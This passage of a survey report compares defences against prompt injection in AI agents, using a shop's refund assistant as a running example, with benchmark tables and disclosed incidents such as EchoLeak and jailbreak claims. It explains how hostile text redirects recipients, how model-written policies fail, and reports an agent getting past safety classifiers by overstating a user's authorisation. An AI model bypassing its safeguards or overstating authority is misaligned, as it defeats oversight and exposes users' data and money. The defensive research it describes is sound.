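Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, addresses a different weakness of the two-model pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to send an email, but the quarantined model has to find the address. Hostile text in the notes could make it return someone else's address, which would send the document to the wrong person. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepted this as a flaw in the earlier proposal.

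CaMeL starts with the privileged model writing a complete program in a restricted form of Python. The model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no tool results. For the cracked kettle, the program might look like this:

```python
order = look_up_order(4417)
page = search_help("damaged goods")
photo_needed = ask_quarantined(
    "Does a refund need a photograph?", page, bool)
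if photo_needed:
    reply("Please send us a photograph of the damage.")
else:
    refund(order.number, order.price)
    send_email(order.email, "Your refund is on its way.")
```

A special interpreter then runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. It attaches tags, called capabilities in CaMeL, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these tags as recording a value's sources and who may read it. Here the interpreter tags the order as trusted because it comes from the shop's own database. The help page is untrusted because it includes public comments, and `photo_needed` is also untrusted because the quarantined model derived it from that page.

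Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags. The policy allows or denies the call and gives a reason. A policy for the shop's email tool could require a trusted recipient. It would allow the email above because the address comes from the order. If the program had taken the address from the help page, the policy would deny the call, or the program could ask a person to approve it.

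Untrusted data can still determine which of the two branches of the `if` runs, but it can't add a third. The shop therefore has to decide whether to allow refunds in a branch selected by an untrusted answer. CaMeL can take the condition into account as well as the arguments. If the policy forbids such refunds, this program can never pay anyone, but if it allows them, a false comment about photographs could lead to a refund without a photograph. The better solution is to keep the rule on a page that only staff can edit.

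### What CaMeL's checks cost

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models, with and without its policy checks. They compared it with their own agent, Randori.

| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks, completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, no policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, no policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
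| CaMeL, policy checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

Writing the program in advance stopped almost every attack, even without the policy checks. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a user task with an attack, the attacker needed a tool call that no sensible program for the user's task would contain. The policy checks stopped the few remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. The task-completion figures come from only 16 tasks, with margins of error above 20 percentage points, and the attacks were a fixed set. The policy checks would look more valuable against an attacker who targeted the arguments of planned calls.

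Stronger models should complete some of the tasks that CaMeL now fails. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, without attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 of the others, the program didn't do what the user had asked, which a better planner might fix. But in at least 17, the policy blocked a legitimate task, and a better planner can't help if the task requires sending untrusted data to a protected tool.

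Randori avoids some of these blocks through endorsement. While writing the program, before any outside data arrives, the privileged model can mark particular untrusted values as acceptable for a sensitive call. Without endorsement, the share of tasks MiMo completed fell from 64.6% to 54.2%. Reviewers can find these exceptions in the program. Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking that let private data influence a later step without its tag. They built Randori on an interpreter with a computer-checked proof that rules out such gaps.

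Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specified. The attacker had replaced the file. Blocking the payment would have meant refusing the task, because the user had told the agent to follow the file. The CaMeL paper reports the same case in its own tests and places it outside CaMeL's threat model.

A policy that runs before each call also can't require something to happen later. CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, analyses the whole program before it runs. The shop could require that every refund be followed by a confirmation email:

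$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{refund} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AF}\,\text{email})$$

$\mathbf{A}$ means "on every path", $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", and $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually". If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path as a counterexample, and the privileged model can repair the program before any tool runs.

### FIDES, IPIGuard and DRIFT

CaMeL fixes the whole program in advance, which suits tasks whose steps a planner can foresee. Three other designs leave more decisions until the task is under way.

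FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, fixes the rules but lets the model choose one action at a time, as in an ordinary agent. Every piece of data has a label that records who may read it and whether its source is trusted. When data is combined, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. If the customer and the staff may read one record, and the staff and a supplier may read another, only the staff may read a text based on both. FIDES hides a tool result in a variable only if reading it would give the conversation a stricter label. The model can open the variable, but from then on the policy blocks any sensitive call that requires a trusted context.

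With GPT-4o and no policy checks, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attackers' goals on AgentDojo and FIDES carried out 21. With the checks on, neither carried out any, after Costa and colleagues discounted cases they thought the benchmark misjudged. Averaged over the four workplaces, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without the checks and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with them, so hiding data selectively recovered only some of the loss. A stronger model raised FIDES from 41% to 68% on the travel tasks.

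In *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model fixes a graph of tool calls based on the user's request, with arrows showing which call needs which result. It leaves unknown arguments blank and fills them in as results arrive. It can later add only calls that read data without changing anything. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence cut average attack success from 13.2% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 67.0% of tasks, down from 68.0% without the defence. It used about 2.4 times as many tokens.

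These utility figures are better than CaMeL's, but the separation is weaker. The model that fills in the arguments reads the untrusted results, so the design's structure doesn't prevent hostile text from changing the recipient of a planned payment. IPIGuard tries to counter such text by faking any additional call the text seems to request, so that the model returns to the original task. An and colleagues also treat read-only calls as safe, which is doubtful for web pages because requesting a page can send private data to whoever runs the site, as Willison warned in 2023.

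DRIFT fixes an expected sequence of calls and a checklist for their arguments, and then allows changes. In Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, a language model reviews each departure from the sequence. Calls that only read data go ahead. Calls that change data or affect other people go ahead only if the reviewer thinks they fit the user's request, and otherwise the program asks the user. Another model removes conflicting instructions from tool results before the agent reads them. Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time to an agent using GPT-4o-mini:

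| Parts of DRIFT in use | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Fixed plan, with reviewed changes | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| The same, with instructions removed from results | 57.3% | 1.4% |

Allowing changes recovered about three-quarters of the lost tasks but more than doubled the attack success rate. The final step lowered the rate again, but it relies on a model recognising hostile text, the kind of safeguard the other designs try to avoid. Attacks adapted to that model raised the rate only to about 2%.

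DRIFT used about three times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and CaMeL used more than seven times as many. With this fairly weak model, CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks in a harder benchmark. All the defences that Li and colleagues tried, including their own, did poorly on that benchmark.

| Design | Fixed before untrusted text arrives | What untrusted text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
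| Two-model pattern | Which calls the privileged model makes | The contents of variables |
| Type-directed separation | The types and choices that can cross | Numbers and choices, and the actions based on them |
| CaMeL | The whole program and the policy | Values, and which written branch runs |
| FIDES | The labels and the policy | The plan, within the policy |
| IPIGuard | Every call that changes something | Arguments, and extra calls that read data |
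| DRIFT | An expected sequence and a checklist | Arguments, and any changes the reviewer accepts |

### Agents that call other agents

A guarantee that holds for one agent may not hold for a group of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) examined systems in which one agent calls another as a tool. Each agent treats the message it receives as a trusted request from its user. If the calling agent puts untrusted text into that message, the text loses its tag, and the receiving agent can write a program based on it. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that an attack could succeed this way even when every agent ran CaMeL.

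The shop's triage agent could create the same problem by copying a help page into its message to the refund agent. The remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so that the data keeps its tags and the receiving planner never reads it. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The channels reduced utility, but only modestly for the strongest models.

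Separation is also harder for agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. A planner that can't see the screen has to plan in advance for every pop-up and failed click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that the programs needed for this averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. Their version of CaMeL kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, which is more than one might expect without access to the screen, but still a large loss for everyday use.

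### False data in a correct plan

Foerster and colleagues distinguish control flow from data flow. Control flow is which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is the values that fill the arguments and decide the conditions. Separation protects control flow, but a program can still follow its plan exactly and do the wrong thing because a value is incorrect.

Neither narrow types nor a valid schema prevents this. In the shopping test, one hostile review barely moves the median, but a seller who wrote most of a product's reviews could set it without any prompt injection. Jacob and colleagues say misinformation is arguably a separate problem from injection, but accept that it can still harm the agent's work. The distinction is fair, but a shop loses the same money on an undeserved refund whether injection or misinformation caused it.

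Policies can help when a tool's arguments have a clear meaning. For example, the shop can require the refund amount to come from the order record. The meaning of a click depends on what is under the pointer, so Foerster and colleagues tested other checks, such as comparing the screen with the page's underlying code or asking a second model. Attacks could get past both, and the researchers expect any defence of this kind to be probabilistic. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports more generally that separating instructions from data does not by itself separate trusted data from untrusted data.

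### Free text and the user's own request

In the first example, the privileged model emailed a summary it had never read. The separation would have worked as intended even if the summary had been empty, misleading or insulting. Costa and colleagues point out that a stricter policy could require trusted arguments too, but it would then block every summary of an untrusted page. They also didn't count attacks that changed only the agent's text as real successes. An and colleagues also exclude these attacks from IPIGuard's scope, arguing that they pose limited practical risk because they don't lead to concrete actions.

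That argument is weaker for a shop, because customers act on the emails it sends. Li and colleagues give the example of hidden text that makes an agent recommend a particular hotel, which changes the agent's answer but not its tool calls. A content filter on the outgoing text is still necessary, and in a separated design it may be the only component besides the quarantined model that processes the text before the customer reads it.

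All these designs also trust the user. That makes sense for a personal assistant, because its user has no reason to steal from their own account. But Willison warned that the protection fails if the user pastes in text from elsewhere. An and colleagues argue that users should avoid telling an agent to act on outside content at all.

The shop's user is a customer it doesn't know. If that customer lies about a cracked kettle, CaMeL will still write a correct program to issue the refund, with every value properly tagged. If the customer asks for instructions for making a weapon, the request goes straight to the privileged model, and Jacob and colleagues explicitly treat such jailbreaks as a separate problem. The shop could instead send the customer's message to the quarantined model and pass only an order number and a reason from a fixed list to the privileged model. That would prevent the customer's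 wording from determining which tool is called, but the shop would still have to check whether the claim is true.

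## What allow-lists and action policies achieve, and who writes them

An allow-list limits an assistant to a list of permitted tools, argument values or destinations, and the program refuses everything else. An action policy is a broader set of rules that can include conditions, such as a limit that depends on the customer's order. Neither depends on recognising hostile text, because a refund to an unlisted account fails whatever led the model to request it. The protection varies a great deal depending on whether a developer, a language model or the user writes the rules.

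### A policy for the refund tool

An allow-list can restrict tools, argument values or destinations. The shop might let its refund agent use only the tools for searching the help pages, looking up an order, issuing a refund and sending an email. It might also cap the amount of a refund, and allow emails only to the address on the order. A destination is usually an argument too, but it deserves its own list because it determines who gets the money or the data.

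Suppose the shop lets the assistant choose where a refund goes, because some customers have closed the card they paid with. The refund tool gets an extra field, `pay_to`, and the shop's program applies this policy before every refund:

```
allow refund when
    amount_cents <= order.price_cents
    and order.days_since_delivery <= 30
    and pay_to in [order.card, order.shop_credit]

refuse every other refund
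```

As before, the program takes `order` from the shop's own database, not from the model. The table traces two calls, the first prompted by the customer with the cracked kettle and the second by a hostile comment on a help page.

| Check | Refund to the customer's card | Refund to an account named in the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool on the list? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the amount within the price? | Yes, €38 of €38 | Yes, €38 of €38 |
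| Was delivery within 30 days? | Yes, six days ago | Yes, six days ago |
| Is the destination on the list? | Yes | No |
| Result | The program pays | The program refuses |

An allow-list of tools would have let the second call through, even with a cap on the amount. Only the list of allowed destinations stops it. Like a schema, the policy can't check whether the kettle was really broken.

### The same rules in the prompt and in code

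The shop could instead write these rules into the system prompt, which helps but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. In the GAP benchmark, all six models still attempted forbidden calls when the prompt told them to check authorisation first. A list in code applies to every call that passes through it, including calls from a model that has ignored its prompt.

Listing the permitted tools in the prompt and enforcing the list in code is better than relying on code alone, because a model that knows the list wastes fewer attempts on blocked calls. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, did both with four recent models. Across all four models' runs on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, the code blocked only one call. These runs included no attacks, so the result shows that models usually follow a list when they aren't under attack.

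### Progent

The shop's assistant has one job, so a developer can write its policy once. A general-purpose assistant might summarise an inbox and later pay a bill, and a policy that suits one task is wrong for the other. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a new policy for each task, and ordinary code enforces it.

Each Progent rule allows or forbids one tool, with conditions on its arguments. It also determines whether, after a refusal, the program stops the agent, asks the user, or returns a message so that the agent can try something else. The program checks each call against the forbidding rules first, then the allowing rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. The rules use the JSON Schema format, so an ordinary schema validator can enforce them. Developers can add fixed rules, which take priority over any rules the model writes.

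The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the tool definitions, before any untrusted text arrives. But if the user asks the agent to work through a to-do list in an email, nobody knows which tools it needs until it has read the email. Progent therefore lets the model revise the policy as tool results come in, so the model may be reading hostile text when it makes those revisions.

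To contain this risk, Progent compares each revised policy $P'$ with the current policy $P$. Let $A(P)$ be the set of all calls that $P$ allows. A revision takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A solver, a program that decides whether logical statements can be true, checks this condition without using a language model. For example, lowering the refund limit from €100 to €38 would pass. Adding a new payment recipient would fail, and would need approval from a person or under a rule the developer has set. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval. However, this guarantee covers only changes to the first policy, which may itself allow too much.

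Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 2.5% with the first policy alone, and to 1.0% with revisions, even though the program approved every expansion automatically. Only 6% of revisions were expansions. With a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject any malicious recipient, which a tired user might not do.

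On Agent Security Bench, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones, and handwritten rules stopped those as well. However, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), an outside assessment, points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them.

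### Progent on a small open model

In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues reported an independent reproduction of Progent in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to act and to write the policies. They paired eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo workplaces with the attackers' goals and ran the whole study three times. They also tried an adaptive attack on the model that revises the policy, the part of Progent that hostile text can influence.

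| Workplace | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

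Progent cut successful attacks about sixfold, and the adaptive attack did not raise the average. The Workspace rows add nothing to this comparison, because no injection succeeded there even without a defence. Excluding them, the averages are 38.7% without Progent and 6.4% with it, still a sixfold reduction.

Narisetty and colleagues are cautious about the adaptive result because they tested one weak model with one attack template. They also suspect that changing the attack to persuade the policy writer made the agent less likely to comply. The low figure may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They did not try automatically optimised attacks or attacks that use only tools the policy allows. Adaptive attacks defeated most of the twelve defences in earlier tests, so it is encouraging that Progent held up at all, but its attackers made much less effort.

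The defence also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and with it the agent completed far fewer tasks in two of the three workplaces.

### Fifteen models that write their own rules

In *CapLite* (November 2026), Xu, Liu and Nakayama asked more broadly whether small models can write the rules meant to contain them. The study covered 15 open models, 13 of them with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. They tested four existing defences and one of their own, using the same model for every role within a defence. The model that an attack might mislead therefore also wrote the policy for Progent, the call graph for IPIGuard, the expected call sequence and checklist for DRIFT, or the program for CaMeL.

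Each defence was tested on 929 attacked AgentDojo cases with each of the 15 models, for a total of 13,935. The table shows averages across the models.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks | Models with a successful attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 (16.7%) | 15 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 (4.9%) | 14 | 63,400 |
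| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 (3.1%) | 13 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 (1.5%) | 11 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 (0.1%) | 3 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 0 | 17,100 |

When a model wrote a policy, graph or checklist too loosely, the code enforced it as written and the attack went through. With Llama-3.1-8B, more attacks succeeded with Progent (38) and IPIGuard (71) than with no defence (33). DRIFT looks more effective than it was, because the four models that let no attack through with it did too little to be hijacked, completing fewer than 10% of their tasks.

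CaMeL mostly failed closed. Its developers wrote the security policies and the model wrote only the program, so a mistake by the model usually produced a program that wouldn't run. This happened in more than 15% of cases on eight of the 15 models, and in 68% on Granite-4.2-8B, because that model returned no code. When a program didn't run, the user's task wasn't completed, but the attacker gained nothing either. Of the 20 attacks that succeeded against CaMeL, 17 were on a single model.

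Xu and colleagues found that larger models didn't write reliably better rules. In the Qwen3 family, the largest model's Progent policies were about as effective as the smallest model's. Both stopped a little over half of the attacks that succeeded without a defence, reducing them from 63 to 28 on the smallest model and from 278 to 132 on the largest. The attack success rate with Progent was still higher on the largest model (14.2%, compared with 3.0% on the smallest) because that model carried out more attacks when it had no defence.

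That is much less protection than Shi and colleagues found with GPT-4o, where Progent stopped about 39 attacks in 40. The tests differ in several ways, but the quality of the policy writer probably explains much of the difference. Shi and colleagues also tried several other hosted models as policy writers, and the attack success rate stayed below 5% with all of them. A developer who runs a small model locally could therefore have a stronger model write the policy, or avoid using a model-written policy.

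### How CapLite derives its policy

CapLite takes the second approach. Fixed rules sort the tools by the verbs in their names and descriptions, so whoever names the tools in effect writes part of the policy. CapLite treats a tool that starts with "get" or "search" as read-only, and one that starts with "send" or "pay" as a write tool because it has an effect. The program refuses any tool it can't classify. "Refund" isn't among the listed verbs, so the shop's refund tool would not work until the developer renamed it, started its description with a verb such as "pay", or extended the list.

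The rules also sort the arguments of each write tool. Message text, dates and fixed choices go into separate groups. Every other argument, such as a recipient, amount, account number or web address, counts as an authority argument, meaning that it determines whom or what the call affects.

The model first plans its write calls from the user's request alone. It can then read files and web pages to fill gaps in the plan, but it can't add another write call. Before each planned call $w$, ordinary code compares the set of its authority arguments, $K(w)$, with the set of values that the user's request $q$ states, $G(q)$. The call runs only if

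$$K(w) \subseteq G(q)$$

The match has to be exact, so a request that mentions 100 doesn't permit a payment of 1. If a value appears only in a tool result, CapLite prompts the user to confirm it.

No attack succeeded in the 13,935 cases. Xu and colleagues also ran three other attacks on eight of the models, two of them designed against CapLite, and none of those succeeded either. Blocking every attack required both the final check and the rule that the model can't add write calls after reading untrusted text. When they removed the check, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded, and when they kept the check but dropped the rule, 53 did.

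### What CapLite costs and what it leaves open

With no attack, the models completed 59.4% of tasks without a defense but only 28.1% with CapLite. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the gap to poor planning by small models. In 43% of the failures, the plan contained the wrong write calls or no write calls. In another 38%, nothing blocked the plan, but the task still failed. Only 8% of the failures were due to requests for confirmation, which always went unanswered in the test.

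Small models can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen3.5-9B completed 93.8% of the tasks without a defence and 27.8% with CapLite. An ordinary agent can read a record, act on it, and then decide what to do next, whereas CapLite has to fix every write call in advance, and its plan can't repeat a step for each record or choose between branches. A better model may write better plans, but they would still have these limits.

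Hostile text can still affect the wording of a message, dates and times, which records the agent reads, and the final answer to the user. The last check also skips fixed choices, such as the access level on a shared file, although an earlier step limits the values that the model can look up for them. CapLite does not defend against attacks that only aim to put a particular sentence in the answer, and the attack counts leave out these 20 cases per model.

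Like the separated designs, CapLite trusts the user, which is a problem for the shop. A customer who asks for a refund on the kettle without giving the amount would have to confirm the €38, which is only an inconvenience. But if the customer asked for €99, the amount would be in the request, so the call would pass unless the shop also compared it with the price in the order record.

### Lists that are too broad or too tight

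A list of allowed tools is too broad whenever the attacker wants to use the same tool as the user. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. The agent needs tools to list transactions and send money, so the list has to permit both, and the agent could then send any amount to anyone. Fixed limits on the arguments don't solve this, because nobody knows the right recipient or amount until the agent has read the transactions.

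Their system, Sapien, uses rules that can refer to earlier steps. A policy for this request could require the agent to list the transactions first, and then let it send money only to a sender in last week's list and only for the matching amount. As in Progent, a language model writes the policy, but it reads only the user's request and the tool documentation. However, if the user has delegated a task to an outside source, such as a to-do list, Sapien writes that part of the policy after the agent has fetched the source.

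To test the policies, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker completely controlled the agent. They checked whether a policy permitted any series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This is a harder test than measuring how often injections succeed against a model, and its result doesn't depend on the model's own resistance.

| Test | Attacks blocked, list of tools | Attacks blocked, Sapien |
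|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 32% | 65% |

The lists of tools did so badly on Toolathlon because its tasks are longer and the researchers chose attack goals that used the same tools and data as each task. Most of the attacks that got past Sapien depended on the content of a file, message or answer, which can't be checked by rules in code. Others succeeded because the model had written a loose policy, for example one that named the right folder but not the right file.

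With Sapien, models completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. But writing the policy took between 43 and 100 seconds on average, which a customer in a chat window would notice. The shop can avoid this delay by writing its policy once, since all its requests are of a few known kinds.

How tightly a policy can restrict an agent also depends on how specific the tools are. A rule can check the amount and recipient passed to a payment tool, but a tool that runs any Python code can do almost anything, so an allow-list that includes it hardly restricts the agent. Developers who want a tight policy should therefore start by giving the agent narrow tools.

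Lists can also be too restrictive, especially when a task changes as the agent works. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks in which the agent has to adjust its plan, for instance because a website requires it to log in first. On average, each task took about seven steps and offered 33 tools.

| Agent's model in *AgentDyn* | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
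|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 13.3% |

Progent kept successful attacks below 2% for these models, but often by blocking the agent from doing anything useful. With so many tools, the policy writer's small mistakes about what the agent needed added up until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. A simpler defence, which removes apparently irrelevant tools before the task starts, did no better and reduced GPT-4o to 8.3%. These are old models, and a newer one might write better policies, as the Sapien results suggest. Somebody would also have to maintain the shop's own policy. If the shop started offering exchanges, for instance, they would have to add the new tool and decide on its limits.

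Checking each call separately against a list also misses cases where several permitted steps together break a rule, which *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) discusses. Rules about earlier steps, like Sapien's, cover some of these cases. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of calls. It includes a proof that every run that doesn't end in an error complies with these rules, but the proof covers only the rules the developer wrote.

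### Human approval and fatigue

No list can cover every legitimate request, so most systems pass some calls to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the program first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then runs those on a low-risk list, and asks a person about the rest. Developers sort the actions by possible damage and reversibility, much as in OpenAI's risk ratings. In the shop, the program would run a search, block a refund to an unknown account, and ask a member of staff about a refund above €100.

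The set of actions that need a person's approval has to stay small, because approving easily becomes a habit, as Anthropic's figures for Claude Code suggest. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do.

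User fatigue can also affect what the policy allows. Many coding agents let the user approve an action once or for the rest of the session, and the second option adds an entry to an allow-list. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. A product that turned repeated approvals into permanent permissions would be basing its policy on the choices of users who might not have been reading the prompts. One practitioner described the opposite problem, in which the agent carried on in a different way after several refusals and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

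*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that policies users wrote in advance, before they could get tired, blocked less overreach than asking them about each action. The difference was 25 percentage points in the initial sample of 94 people, but its size is uncertain (95% confidence interval 10 to 40 points) because only 16 people were in the policy group. Asking about each action was also unreliable, since people approved 40% of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

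People may judge a whole plan more carefully than a single step. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes and 3% of individual requests. Users probably reject some plans for their quality rather than their safety, but the rejections at least show that they read the plans. Progent's approach of asking only about expansions of the agent's permissions is promising for a similar reason, because users get few questions and each is about what the agent will be able to do from then on.

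The shop is in a better position than most users of coding agents, because it can assign approvals to trained staff who see only a few large refunds a day. But they can't check a request that shows only "refund, €120, damaged", so the screen should also show the order, the price, the customer's earlier refunds and the photograph of the damage.

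## What disclosed incidents and developers' own tests show

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated workplaces. Evidence about products in use comes mainly from disclosed incidents and from the test results that developers publish in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Both sources are incomplete, because an incident becomes public only if somebody notices and reports it, and developers choose which of their own tests to publish.

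### A data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's own emails, files and chats. On 11 June 2025, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2025-32711, also called EchoLeak. An outsider could use injected text to extract private data from Copilot without the affected employee clicking on anything. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. The attacker needed no account on the victim's system and could expose a lot of confidential data but tamper with little.

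Copilot's permission model was the safeguard that failed, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Permissions normally determine which documents an employee may open. Here the employee was entitled to open the documents, but a stranger's email could influence what Copilot did with them. This is the confused deputy problem that the National Cyber Security Centre describes. A rule to prevent it has to track where text came from as well as who is asking, as the labels in FIDES do.

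Microsoft had already fixed the flaw when it published the advisory, and customers had nothing to install. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, another copy of the record, marks the product as a hosted service, so Microsoft could make the repair on its own servers for every customer at once. Microsoft's one-sentence description of the flaw leaves out what the company changed, so other developers can't learn much from the repair.

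Researchers demonstrated the leak, and RedGem's *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence that criminals used it. That is reassuring, but users have little reason to report a leak that requires no action from them.

### Demonstrations in 2026

Microsoft disclosed another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-26129, in May 2026 in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Information disclosure can result from an ordinary software bug or from injected text, so the title alone doesn't show that this flaw, like EchoLeak, involved injected text.

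In August, Townsend (2026) reported in SecurityWeek that researchers had bypassed the safety guardrails of the chatbots xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini. Such a demonstration shows that a bypass is possible, but not how often it works or whether anyone else has used it.

Hackers and developers can disagree about whether a bypass occurred at all. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker's claim to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June. Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes, because the two sides may define success differently.

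### What criminals typed

Evidence of actual misuse is rarer. Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, published some on 4 August 2026, drawn from AI prompt histories that criminals had accidentally exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The logs came from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Hackers of all skill levels had used these tools to develop attacks and find exploitable flaws in software.

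Talos concluded that guardrails "did not provide much protection", and Infosecurity Magazine (2026) adds that this was true across models and platforms. Most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied, according to the Talos report as quoted in IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*. Talos found no sophisticated technical tricks.

The logs come from criminals who left their prompt histories exposed. They are probably less careful than most, and may be less skilled, so more technical methods could be more common among those who weren't caught. The logs are still good evidence that an attacker often doesn't need such methods.

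It isn't surprising that a plain claim of permission works. Security professionals legitimately ask for much of the same help, so whether a request is acceptable depends on a permission that the model can't verify from the conversation, which is Li and Zhao's point about authority. A model would be useless to these professionals if it refused every such request, but it would help criminals if it accepted every claim.

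Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 shows the same trade-off. The card also covers Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Testers gave Mythos 5.1 the tools of Claude Code and made 61 malicious requests ten times each. It refused 90.3% of them, and helped with 98.4% of requests that were sensitive but permitted. When it operated a computer through the screen or command line, it refused 85.7% of malicious tasks. These runs left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products. The 90% refusal rate does not necessarily contradict the Talos logs, because the test used requests that the model should clearly refuse, and a criminal who is refused can try again with a better story. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of permission it can't verify more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

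Agents can also make false claims to each other about what a user has authorised. Anthropic monitored its internal traffic and found that Fable 5.1 worked around safety classifiers in less than 0.01% of completions, sometimes by overstating the user's authorisation. One case began without any outside attack, when a subordinate agent refused to review some code because it had no direct order from the user.

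One remedy is to check the claim outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes verification programmes through which organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for the less restricted model. The shop already makes a similar check when it looks up an order in its own database instead of relying on the price the customer gives.

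All of the evidence above concerns users who misuse a model directly. There is less evidence of criminal interest in indirect injection. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for it. This is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't establish that they have stolen anything that way.

### Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1

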